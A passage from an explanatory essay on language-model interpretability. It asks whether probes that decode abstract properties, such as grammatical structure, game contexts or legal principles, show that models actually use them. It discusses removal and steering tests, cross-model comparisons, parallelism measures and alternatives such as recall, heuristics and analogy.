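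Removal tests can also miss a property that the model uses. Davies and colleagues point out that when Elazar and colleagues removed properties from early layers of BERT, an older language model, later layers could often recover them, probably because BERT also stored them in a non-linear form. A model that keeps answering correctly after a removal may therefore still be using the property.

A probe can decode information from a model even when removing that information doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small, two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Linear probes could predict how many brackets were open, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. Removing that information from the residual stream didn't reduce accuracy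 on those versions. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. But further interventions showed that the removed directions helped determine where attention went, so the networks apparently used the information in a way that the removal test missed.

Tiwari and colleagues found a less extreme divergence in Gemma 2 9B. They split a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features, then removed some of these while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements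 and tested them on the other, where the figures were 12%, 9% and 1%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe had some effect on the answers, but the probe's largest weights were a poor guide to what the model relied on.

Even when a signal transfers to new prompts, that doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. According to *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear probe on Gemma could detect whether a gain or loss had been realised, for instance by selling an asset. The signal generalised to prompts not used to find it, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. There is evidence of (c) for that signal, but not of (d).

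A model may also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count there. Researchers who intervene only where a probe works best may therefore miss activations that affect the answer.

Causal probing changes a property instead of deleting it. Davies and colleagues use a causal probing method called CALM to measure competence. They alter the model's activations until a probe reads a different value for the property, then check whether the model's answer changes as it should. This works with non-linear probes too. For example, suppose a model has to fill the gap in "A laser is a ... which creates coherent light". Changing its representation of the relation "is a kind of" should alter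 the answer "device", but changing its representation of "is part of" should not.

Davies and colleagues tried this with 14 such relations on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Both models answered correctly about 31% of the time, but BERT's answers followed the expected pattern more closely, with an average score of 0.381 compared with RoBERTa's 0.334. A model that reacted equally to every change would score 0.071. Two models can therefore perform equally well while relying on the relevant property to different degrees. The difference is modest, though, and an alteration designed to change a probe's reading may do so without changing what the model relies on.

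### A test for one principle

Researchers could combine these safeguards to test for the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. In the market dispute, the best pitch goes to the trader with the longest unbroken attendance. Two versions can use exactly the same words:

- Ames, who had attended for 210 days, locked up the van of Bell, who had attended for 240.
- Ames, who had attended for 240 days, locked up the van of Bell, who had attended for 210.

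Bell then misses a day and loses his record, so the principle counts against Ames only in the first version. A classifier that only counts words can't tell the versions apart.

A probe might still succeed by detecting that the smaller number comes first. The researchers should vary the order of the traders and add versions in which Bell's van breaks down by itself, so that the same numbers appear without wrongdoing. They should fit the probe on several settings, such as markets, exams and auctions, and test it on others, such as elections. The same kind of probe should fail when fitted to an untrained network or to the text alone. The model also has to decide the cases itself, and the researchers should use only pairs in which it gets both versions right.

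If the probe transfers, the next step is to change what it reads:

$$h' = h + (m - \hat{v}\cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

$m$ is the probe's average reading for cases in which the wrongdoer gained nothing. This change should make the model give Ames the pitch in the first version. In the second version, the same change should make the model refuse him if $m$ is instead the average for cases in which the wrongdoer gained something. The researchers should then make changes of the same size along at least 99 random directions. If none of these has as large an effect, $p$ is at most 1/100. The steering experiment on Supreme Court cases did not include this comparison.

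Random directions are a fairly weak control, because most of them barely affect anything the model uses. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds two other controls: directions fitted to shuffled labels and directions at right angles to the one under test. A small model did worse than chance on prompts with repeated names, and a linearly decodable direction for repetition seemed a possible cause. If it was the cause, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to as low as 0.230, while removing the control directions left it roughly unchanged. The direction affected the output, but not as the hypothesis predicted, so the researchers in the legal experiment should state in advance which way each answer ought to change.

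The researchers also need to check that the intervention changed the principle and not the facts. If the model now gives Ames the pitch, it may be treating him as the trader who was ahead all along. They should ask it, under the same intervention, who had the longer record and who locked up the van. If it still answers both correctly, and the same direction changes its decisions about exams and elections in the predicted way, that would be good evidence for version (d). If the intervention changes only the model's account of the records, the probe has found a representation of attendance.

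## Do models with more readable abstractions perform better?

A test like the one with Ames and Bell would show whether one model uses one principle. Researchers can test whether abstraction matters for performance more generally by comparing many models, or many runs of the same models, to see whether those with more readable abstractions answer better. The most informative comparisons come from grammar, logic puzzles and artificial games, where researchers know both the right answers and the structure behind them.

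A correlation between readable abstractions and performance would support the claim that competence requires abstract representation, but the claim doesn't strictly predict one. If competence requires only some minimum of abstract representation, models that all exceed that minimum could differ in readability without differing in performance.

### Grammar in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison for English grammar, using 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measured performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. One pair is "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 constructions, across 13 grammatical phenomena.

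To measure representation, they tested how much of each sentence's dependency tree a linear probe could recover. A dependency tree links every word to the word it depends on. In the example, "prints" depends on "aggravate", because it is the verb's subject, and "vase" depends on "prints". The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that the researchers fit so that

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

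where $h_i$ holds the activations for word $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. "Prints" and "aggravate" are one link apart, while "vase" and "aggravate" are two. The researchers fitted the probe to about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text. They then applied it to the grammatical BLiMP sentences, joined up the words it placed closest together, and counted the share of true links recovered. They also tried a variant built from a rotation and a rescaling, and a head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on.

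With one data point per model, they fitted a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \text{error}$$

For the structural probe, $\beta_1$ was 0.133, so a model from which the probe recovered ten percentage points more of the links was about 1.3 points more accurate. This slope was not statistically significant ($p = 0.117$). The variant gave a similar slope of 0.127 ($p = 0.157$), and the head-word probe gave a slope of zero ($p = 0.998$).

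Agarwal and colleagues then tested the 13 phenomena separately. After correcting for running 13 tests, they found a significant link for the structural probe and its variant in only one phenomenon, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. They found no significant link for subject–verb agreement, which seems to depend heavily on sentence structure.

Even the one positive result may be a coincidence. The researchers also fitted a control probe that predicts how similar two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. The control compares only words with the same part of speech, so it should contain little about grammar. Unlike the control tasks discussed earlier, it tests whether generally good activations explain the correlation. Yet its score was significantly related to accuracy on irregular word forms, with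 an adjusted R² of 0.299, compared with 0.268 for the structural probe on "herself" and similar words.

They also compared the probe and the model sentence by sentence. To choose "aggravate" over "aggravates", a model needs to know that the subject is "prints", so the critical link is the one between those two words. The researchers tested four difficult constructions that each have such a link. In three of them, for most models, the probe's success at finding the link matched the model's success at choosing the sentence only 40 to 60% of the time. If the probe finds the link in a share $a$ of sentences and the model is right in a share $b$, two unrelated successes would match at a rate of

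$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

When $a$ is one half, this is 50% regardless of the model's accuracy. The observed match was therefore roughly what we would expect if finding the link were unrelated to answering correctly.

### What the grammar result rules out

Agarwal and colleagues found no reliable correlation across models, but their data are compatible with a fairly strong one. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related, such as the four sizes of GPT-2.

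The models were also fairly similar, with average probe scores roughly between 0.65 and 0.8 and overall accuracies between 0.78 and 0.86. A narrow spread weakens a correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.6 across models of very different grammatical ability would fall to about 0.29 in a sample whose probe scores varied only 40% as much.

Another possible reason is that the models organise sentences differently from the trees. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", "have" must agree with "plays", but the grammatical scheme behind the trees links "plays" to "alarmed". A model that linked "plays" directly to "have" would choose the right verb but get a lower probe score. Agarwal and colleagues kept such sentences in the regressions but removed them from the test of critical links, which left only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs for the two agreement constructions.

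A whole-tree score also counts links that don't matter to the question. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a probe that joined each word to the next would recover three of the six links: "The" to "prints", "every" to "vase" and "aggravate" to "Nina". It would score 50% without using any grammar, yet miss the link between "prints" and "aggravate", which determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

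These objections weaken the regressions more than the sentence-by-sentence test, which used only the relevant link and kept only sentences where that link exists. Together, the results are good evidence that a dependency-tree probe is a poor guide to how well a competent model judges grammar, but weaker evidence that grammatical structure is irrelevant to the judgments. A model can get agreement right by representing only whether the subject is plural, and none of the three probes measures that.

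The results also don't provide a counterexample to the claim that competence requires abstract representation, because the study includes no competent model whose grammar is unreadable. All the models judged most pairs correctly, and the probes recovered most of the links from each model's activations. Differences in readability above that level didn't predict performance well.

### Readable answers that models do not give

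Information can also be readable in a model that answers badly. Such cases bear on whether readable information is enough for good performance, rather than whether it is necessary, but they show how far readability and performance can diverge.

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained very small networks of 30 million parameters on an invented world of entities and relations. Each question names an entity and a chain of relations, like "the employer of the sister of Ann", and the answer is the entity at the end of the chain. One network received the questions as arbitrary symbols and another as English-like sentences. For questions that a network was not yet answering correctly, Lam-Muir fitted linear probes to predict the right answer, out of 40 possible answers, from activations that came before the answer.

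| | Symbols | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing from how common each answer is | 4.6% | 4.8% |

For symbols, the probe clearly picked up some signal, though it was still wrong nine times out of ten. For sentences, it was less than one percentage point better than guessing from frequency. The reported $p$ of 0.013 doesn't settle whether even that difference is real, because it comes from comparing the probe with versions fitted to shuffled labels. Those averaged only 2.9%, so they are easier to beat than guessing from frequency.

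The network trained on sentences took 13,055 training epochs to master chains of three relations, then only 8 more to master chains of four. During the first stage, it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-relation test questions correctly, and at the end of that stage it answered none. It may already have built the representations it needed for four relations, and needed only a little more training to use them. Lam-Muir wanted to test this by tracking the probe's accuracy over time, but questions left the sample as soon as the network could answer them. A change in accuracy could therefore have reflected the changing sample instead of changing representations, so Lam-Muir rightly did not plot it.

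A larger discrepancy appears in models of ordinary size. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven versions of Qwen 2.5 7B from different stages of training. They tested them on logic-grid puzzles, chains of deductions, mathematics problems and, for comparison, factual accuracy, using 16 test variants that differed in difficulty and answer format. They fitted a probe to predict the correct answer from the model's last-layer activations before it had written anything. In 10 of the 16 variants, the probe was more accurate than the model's written answers.

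The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to labelled examples of each task, while the model had to answer without this fitting and in a form that a program could mark. The fitting also adjusted the vectors the model uses to read certain tokens, so the probe was not purely linear and had some ability of its own. On the medium and easy multiple-choice deductions, it scored 55% and 57% on an untrained network, where guessing would get 25%. It scored 100% on the trained model, so most of its accuracy above chance still came from the model.

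Post-training raised the accuracy of written answers by as much as 54 percentage points, but probing accuracy usually rose by less than 5 points and never by more than about 12. In these tasks, instruction tuning and training for reasoning mainly improved how the model got from the question to an answer, not what a probe could read before the model started answering. This is a further reason to doubt that tuning created the principles that the Supreme Court probes detected.

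A more direct test is whether the probe's confidence in the correct answer predicts which answers the model gets right. On the hardest true-or-false versions of the three reasoning tasks, the probe's confidence before the model started writing ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.59. After the model had written out its reasoning, the AUC was 0.62 to 0.90. The increase is partly trivial, because by then the text may already state the answer.

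The researchers also replaced a model's written reasoning with other text. Rows of dots and reasoning about unrelated problems did not make the answer more readable. When the model received reasoning written by another model, its probing accuracy moved towards the other model's. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the extra computation or the differences between the models. So an answer that is readable before reasoning does not guarantee a correct written answer, or predict one well.

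### Measuring whether a representation transfers

Most of these comparisons used ordinary readability, which corresponds to version (b) of the necessity claim. Neuroscientists measure transfer, version (c), in two ways. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is a probe's accuracy on kinds of case it was not fitted on. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between a concept's directions in two settings, averaged over pairs of settings when there are more than two. It is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles.

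Suppose two models each have two activations, with these average values for four types of case:

| Type of case | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools, equal protection doesn't apply | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Schools, equal protection applies | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Voting, equal protection doesn't apply | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Voting, equal protection applies | (2, 3) | (0, 5) |

In Model 1, the principle adds (2, 0) in both settings, so the parallelism score is 1. A probe fitted on school cases checks whether the first activation exceeds 1, and it classifies the voting cases correctly too. In Model 2, the principle adds (2, 0) in school cases and (0, 2) in voting cases, so the score is 0. The same probe gives both types of voting case the same answer, so it is right half the time. A probe fitted on voting cases fails on school cases in the same way, so CCGP is 50%. Ordinary linear decoding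 is still perfect in Model 2, because a probe fitted on examples of all four types can classify them by checking whether three times the first activation plus the second exceeds 4.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how the two measures are related. If the probe's readings in the new setting follow a bell curve, its error rate there is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

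where $\alpha$ is the parallelism score, $d$ is the distance between cases with and without the concept in the new setting, $\sigma$ is the spread of the readings and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $d$ is four times $\sigma$, the error is 2% for parallel directions, 16% for a score of 0.5 and 50% for a score of 0. The formula assumes that researchers reset the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the new cases. A probe that keeps its old threshold can do worse.

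Pretrained language models have some representations that transfer well. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used simple patterns such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow. They fitted probes to recognise the pattern in one set of words and tested them on a set with no words in common. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to read.

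The same researchers report that accuracy on reasoning tasks fell most when they removed the attention heads that scored highest on a measure of how heads combine information. But they chose those heads by how their activity varied together while the model solved arithmetic problems, not by whether the heads carried the patterns. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models need representations like the one for ABBA to reason well.

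### A game whose rules reverse

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested directly whether transferable representations accompany better generalisation. In their game, the player must answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". Every 15 to 32 turns, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who has understood the game can then switch all four answers after one mistake, while a player who learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every word.

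Eleven open base models, including the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B, each completed 30 sessions with the history of the game in the prompt. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A session counted as showing inference if, after the first mistake following a reversal, the model answered the next new word correctly significantly more often than chance. Only 16.2% of sessions met this criterion, a far smaller share than for people, though larger models met it more often.

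The hidden variable is which of two sets of rules, or contexts, is in force. No single word in the prompt is enough to identify it, because both contexts use the same words, answers and rewards in different combinations. Zeng and Wang fitted a probe for context to the activations just before the answer, using two of the words, and tested whether it worked on the other two.

| Context, just before the answer | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
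|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 78.8% | 86.2% |
| CCGP across words | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

All three measures were higher in sessions with inference. Probes identified the word almost perfectly in both groups, so the difference wasn't a general improvement in readability. But the difference was modest. The parallelism scores correspond to angles of about 66 degrees without inference and 60 degrees with it, so the directions were far from parallel even when inference succeeded.

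Even in sessions without inference, probes could identify the context about 90% of the time just before a new word appeared, compared with 92% in sessions with inference. Parallelism differed more, at about 0.60 without inference and 0.70 with it. Zeng and Wang suggest that the models usually have the context available and that success depends on how regularly they organise it.

The 90% decoding figure may overstate how well the models represented the context. The turns between two reversals form a block and share most of their preceding text. Each session has only 10 to 16 blocks, so a probe with enough activations could learn to recognise each one and memorise its context. Zeng and Wang's tests hold out words, answers and rewards, but not whole blocks. This problem affects both kinds of session, so it better explains why decoding was high than why it differed between them.

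Model size could explain some of the difference, though, because the comparison pools sessions from all 11 models, and larger models both inferred more often and had more readable contexts just before answering. Repeating the comparison within each model would remove this problem. It is more reassuring that, within the sessions that showed inference, the context was less regularly organised on turns where the model made a mistake.

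### Training for regular geometry

In one of two training experiments, Zeng and Wang trained the base models on other sessions of the game, with different made-up words. The share of sessions showing inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. The parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and CCGP, here measured across combinations of answer and reward, rose from 0.591 to 0.666. The training improved both generalisation and geometry, but it could have improved them independently.

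In the other experiment, they sorted the model's activations by context, correct answer and reward, and trained the model only to make the direction for each of these variables the same whatever the values of the other two. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after the mistake rose from 45% to 63%. When they trained only the higher layers this way, accuracy on that word rose by about 21 percentage points. When they trained only the lower layers, it rose by 5 points, which was not significant.

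This is the most direct evidence that abstract geometry helps a model generalise, but the training used the true labels. To make the directions consistent, the model had to arrange its activations according to which context was in force and which answer was correct, so the labels may have taught it the task. Zeng and Wang's description of the method as working without additional annotations is misleading, because somebody has to supply the context and the correct answer for every turn. A fairer control would use the same labels to make the context readable in each setting without making its directions parallel across settings. If inference improved as much, parallelism would not be the cause. Shuffled labels would be another useful control, but Zeng and Wang describe neither.

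The weak effect in the lower layers doesn't answer this objection, because the model would probably learn little from labels there anyway. The two experiments also suggest that more regular geometry doesn't always come with more inference. Geometric training of the higher layers raised their parallelism score to about 0.87, but ordinary training on the game improved accuracy more, with a parallelism score of 0.638 over all layers. The two scores cover different layers, so the comparison is rough.

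### When training makes directions parallel

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why a network would acquire parallel directions at all. In their simplest model, a linear network with one hidden layer learns from data with two yes-or-no properties. Call them the principle $p$ and the setting $s$, each either +1 or −1. The principle can affect the data in the same way in every setting, or its effect can reverse with the setting, which corresponds to the product $ps$. Let $\nu$ be the variance due to the product divided by the variance due to the principle. The parallelism score is then

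$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

This is the fraction of the signal that survived in the earlier example of a probe misled by a by-product, with $\nu = c^2$. If $\nu_x$ is this ratio in the inputs and $\nu_y$ is the ratio in the correct outputs, the score after very long training is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If the principle affects the correct output identically in every setting, $\nu_y$ is zero and the directions become parallel, however tangled the inputs are. If the two effects are equally strong in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$) and $\nu_y$ is 1/9, the score is 0.5. Adding hidden layers brings the score closer to that of the outputs, which is 0.8 in this example. With nine hidden layers, the last hidden layer scores about 0.76.

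Legal principles only partly fit the favourable case. Equal protection favours the same kind of outcome in school and voting cases, but how much it changes the outcome depends on the competing considerations. The better a model predicts real decisions, the more its outputs have to reflect that dependence. If the theory applies, we should expect a principle's directions in different kinds of cases to be only partly parallel, even in a model that weighs the principle correctly.

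The game is a harder case for the theory. Averaged over the four words, the context doesn't favour "left" or "right", so it affects the correct answer only in combination with the word. Taken literally, the theory then predicts no tendency towards parallel directions. But a language model reads the context before the word, so it benefits from keeping track of the context in a form that will work for any of the four words. Once the word appears, the model has to combine it with the context to choose an answer. This would explain why, in sessions with inference, the parallelism score was about 0.70 before the word and 0.55 after it on the same measure. A legal probe at the last token of a prompt might likewise measure the model's state after it has combined the principle with the facts, when the principle is harder to read by itself.

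Parallelism also depends on factors that have little to do with competence, such as the size of a network's starting weights. In the theory, a network that starts with very small weights comes close to perfect parallelism and can stay there for a long time, while one that starts with large weights may never exceed its final parallelism score. Two networks could therefore fit the same data about equally well but differ in how abstract their representations look. Yang and colleagues found the predicted effect of starting weights in small image networks.

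Yang and colleagues prove that two common nonlinearities can't increase parallelism and usually reduce it, at least in very wide networks that meet their assumptions. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, using 18 relations between languages, such as the one between "man" and "hombre". Removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the measured activations increased parallelism for all 18 relations. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, though accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average. A change in how researchers take the measurement can therefore make probes transfer slightly better without improving the model's answers.

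### Familiar cases and new ones

The results fit together better if we separate accuracy on familiar kinds of case from generalisation to new ones. Zeng and Wang kept only sessions in which the model answered better than chance just before the reversals, when it had had time to learn the current rules, so even the sessions without inference showed ordinary learning. In the sessions with inference, one mistake was also enough for the model to change its answers to words it had not yet seen under the new rules. Better geometry went with success at that task. "Better than chance" is a low bar, so the two groups may also have differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy.

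In Agarwal and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models judged common English constructions, which must have appeared many times in their training data. A model can handle different constructions separately, much as a player can learn each made-up word separately, so there is less reason to expect a shared abstract representation to improve its score.

The evidence therefore supports a link between abstraction and generalisation better than a link between abstraction and ordinary accuracy. But the positive evidence is thin, because it comes mainly from one artificial game whose training experiment doesn't separate geometry from labels. It also concerns averages, whereas the necessity claim is about every competent model. A model that reliably inferred the new rules would count strongly against version (c) if probes for context stayed at chance on held-out words at every layer and before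 every answer. Averages over hundreds of sessions could hide such a case.

Bar exam scores are therefore a poor measure to compare with probing results in law, because a model can pass largely on familiar rules. Researchers could instead take a dozen tuned models and measure how well a probe for one principle transfers from cases about markets and exams to cases about elections. They could then compare those scores with each model's accuracy on invented election disputes, controlling for its accuracy on familiar kinds of dispute. If models whose probes transferred poorly did as well as the others on the invented disputes, the link found in the game would not extend to legal principles.

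## How could a model reason well without representing the principle?

Suppose a model decided invented election disputes well even though no probe for the principle transferred to them. It would be reasonable to suspect that the probes had missed a representation of the principle, so critics of the necessity claim would have a much stronger case if they could also explain how the model did without one. There are at least four possible explanations: the model could recall similar decided cases, add up many narrow heuristics, compare cases by analogy, or work the principle out in writing as it answers. Each method should fail on different cases, which makes the explanations testable.

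### Recall and Block's machine

The simplest mechanism is recall, in which the model matches the new facts to a case from its training data and repeats the outcome. Legal tests suggest that models do some of this, since they apply common state rules better than rare ones. But recall should fail on the market dispute, in which Ames locks up Bell's van. The two versions use the same words, so a model that matches cases by their vocabulary would find the same precedent for both and get one wrong.

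In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that converses only by recall. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. The machine takes the first sentence someone types, picks a listed conversation that begins with it, and prints the next sentence. It repeats the search after every remark. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

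Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, and he tentatively suggests that what his machine lacks may involve applying abstract principles. Critics of the necessity claim can use his machine in their argument, but they can't cite him as agreeing with them. The machine is a counterexample only if competence means just giving good answers, which it can do for an hour without representing any principle.

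The obvious objection is size. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences. With 100 sentences in an hour, there are

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply doesn't help here, since the necessity claim concerns trained models of feasible size.

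A model could store a lookup table for a narrow area of law, but it could not fill the table by remembering outcomes. The 26 trade-secret factors that Zhang and Ashley probed can be present or absent in $2^{26}$ combinations, or about 67 million. A table with one yes-or-no answer for each would take up about 8 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of even a small language model. But courts have decided far fewer than 67 million trade-secret cases, so the model would have to work out most of the entries from the cases it had seen. It would also have to recognise each factor in ordinary prose before it could look anything up, which already requires some abstraction from wording.

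### Many narrow heuristics

Block also describes a machine that stores fewer conversations and uses a "bag of tricks", such as replying to certain keywords with stock questions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposed that language models do arithmetic in a somewhat similar way, with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes some answers more likely. For 47 + 38, one heuristic might favour every answer from 80 to 89, and another every answer that ends in 5. The only answer that both favour is 85.

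Individual heuristics can be crude. The paper classifies one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results between 4 and 6, but the ten numbers it promotes most include 948, 891 and 349 as well as 5, 005 and 05. Other neurons presumably have to outweigh its errors. The paper found that such heuristics together explained most of the models' accuracy.

But a later paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and use its geometry to add them. Neurons that seem to implement separate heuristics may therefore all use one regular representation, so evidence of narrow heuristics at one level doesn't rule out something more abstract at another.

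The best-known philosophical example of this comes from Daniel Dennett's *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977). The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program corresponded to an instruction to bring the queen out, and the habit emerged from the rest of its processing. For example, a program that favours positions where its pieces can move to many squares will tend to bring its queen out early, because the queen can't move at all at the start of a game.

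Legal heuristics could combine in the same way. Suppose a model starts with a score of 1.5 for giving Ames the pitch. It subtracts 1 if Ames wronged Bell and another 1 if Ames originally had the shorter record, and refuses him the pitch if the result is negative. In each case below, Bell misses a day only if his van is locked up or breaks down.

| Case | Score | Heuristics | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
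| Ames was behind and locked up Bell's van | −0.5 | Refuse | Counts against Ames |
| Ames was ahead and locked up Bell's van | 0.5 | Award | No reason to refuse |
| Ames was behind and Bell's van broke down | 0.5 | Award | No reason to refuse |
| Ames was behind, stole fruit from Bell, and Bell's van then broke down | −0.5 | Refuse | No reason to refuse |

The heuristics get the first three cases right, though neither involves the idea of profiting from a wrong. They fail on the fourth because the theft had nothing to do with Ames overtaking Bell. More generally, a bag of heuristics should fail when familiar features occur together but are related in an unfamiliar way. The test design described earlier should therefore include cases like the fourth, since a model could pass the other three without checking whether the wrong produced the gain.

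### Analogy without a stated rule

Lawyers often argue from one case to another without stating a rule that covers both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges can agree on outcomes without agreeing on the principles behind them. One judge might refuse Ames the pitch because sabotage is unfair to Bell, and another because rewarding sabotage would encourage more of it. They could keep reaching the same decisions for years without settling which reason is right.

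This shows that a court can be consistent without any principle that all its judges accept. It is weaker evidence about a single reasoner, because each judge still has a reason. The closest parallel in a model would be several components that favour the same answer on different grounds. Sunstein also thinks that analogy requires at least low-level principles, because every case resembles every other in some respect and judges need a principle to decide which resemblances matter.

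A little algebra shows why this matters for language models. Describe each case by two numbers. The first is +1 if someone committed a wrong and −1 if not. The second is +1 if the wrong produced a gain and −1 if it didn't. Suppose the model has two precedents:

- A candidate won a prize by hiding a rival's notes and had to return it: (1, 1), outcome +1.
- A bidder forged a document but would have won the auction anyway, and kept the purchase: (1, −1), outcome −1.

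To decide a new case $x$, the model measures its similarity to each precedent $x_i$ by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. It then weights each precedent's outcome $y_i$ by that similarity:

$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x = (0, 2)\cdot x$$

The left-hand side is analogy, since the model only compares cases. The right-hand side is a direction that picks out gains produced by a wrong. The two calculations always give the same answer, so a model could behave exactly as if it had a direction for the principle without ever computing that direction. (Attention also compares vectors by multiplying and adding, although it processes the similarities further before using them.)

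But the analogy works only because the two numbers already describe the cases in the right terms. If they instead recorded whether a case involved a market or an exam, the precedents would be useless for Ames and Bell. Analogy can work without a stated rule, but it still requires an abstract description of the facts.

There is little evidence that language models reason this way about law. They can recognise a pattern such as ABBA across unrelated words, which is the kind of relational matching that analogy requires. But the reasoning models that compared trade-secret cases found all the significant differences in at most about a third of the pairs. Analogy should fail most clearly when a new case resembles precedents for both sides, or when it shares its topic with one precedent and its structure with another.

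### Working the principle out in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers doesn't need to represent the principle by the time it finishes reading the prompt. It can write that Bell had the longer record, then that Ames gained by locking up the van, and then that people shouldn't profit from their own wrongs. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so each step can be fairly simple.

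JeaniceK and colleagues, whose verdict probes were discussed earlier, studied this process sentence by sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 92 criminal cases for them, each with a defendant, a charge and ambiguous evidence. They ran each case ten times and classed it as ambiguous if the model answered "innocent" three to seven times, which happened in 18 cases.

In one of these cases, police found Steven Brooks with 47 grams of cocaine. The law presumed that anyone with more than 28 grams intended to sell it, although the defendant could rebut the presumption. Brooks said he used 3 to 4 grams a day and had bought in bulk for a discount.

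Researchers replaced single sentences in the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter model. Some replacements hardly affected the verdict, while others changed the results by 40 to 100 percentage points. Most of the influential sentences contained recalled facts, whereas in earlier work on mathematics most were about planning the next step or dealing with uncertainty.

This may not count against the idea that models assemble principles in their written reasoning. The models seem to have assembled evidence, but the categories came from the work on mathematics, and "fact retrieval" included recalling formulas. A sentence that recalled a legal standard could easily have been put in the same category as one that recalled the weight of the cocaine. A better test would put sentences that state a legal standard in their own category.

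The researchers also inserted the word "VERDICT:" after each sentence of an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning and compared the scores it gave to "innocent" and "guilty" as the next word. The model often changed direction late in its reasoning. In the Brooks case, it moved sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the drug equipment, then back to neutral after a sentence giving his explanation for the equipment.

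This is some evidence that the verdict wasn't settled before the model started writing. It is weaker support for the idea that the model was weighing the evidence, because a model that leaned towards whichever side the last sentence favoured would produce the same pattern. Reordering the sentences would help to distinguish the two, since the final verdict should stay much the same if the model were weighing the evidence.

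To see how sentences depended on one another, the researchers deleted each one and measured how the probabilities of later text changed. Most sentences depended mainly on the one just before. Some affected much later ones, but the two sentences often shared phrases such as "the prosecution says", so the effect could have come from copying. Deleting facts from the indictment mainly affected sentences that restated those facts.

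The strongest links in the Brooks case form a chain of sentences that reads like a reasonable argument. It mentions the 28-gram threshold and ends by leaning towards "innocent" because the evidence of intent isn't conclusive. But the chain leaves out what a presumption requires. In it, the model counts the lack of proven sales against the prosecution, although the presumption is supposed to relieve the prosecution of some of its burden of proof. The model had the rule in its prompt and wrote about it at length, but the chain suggests that the model didn't apply the rule properly.

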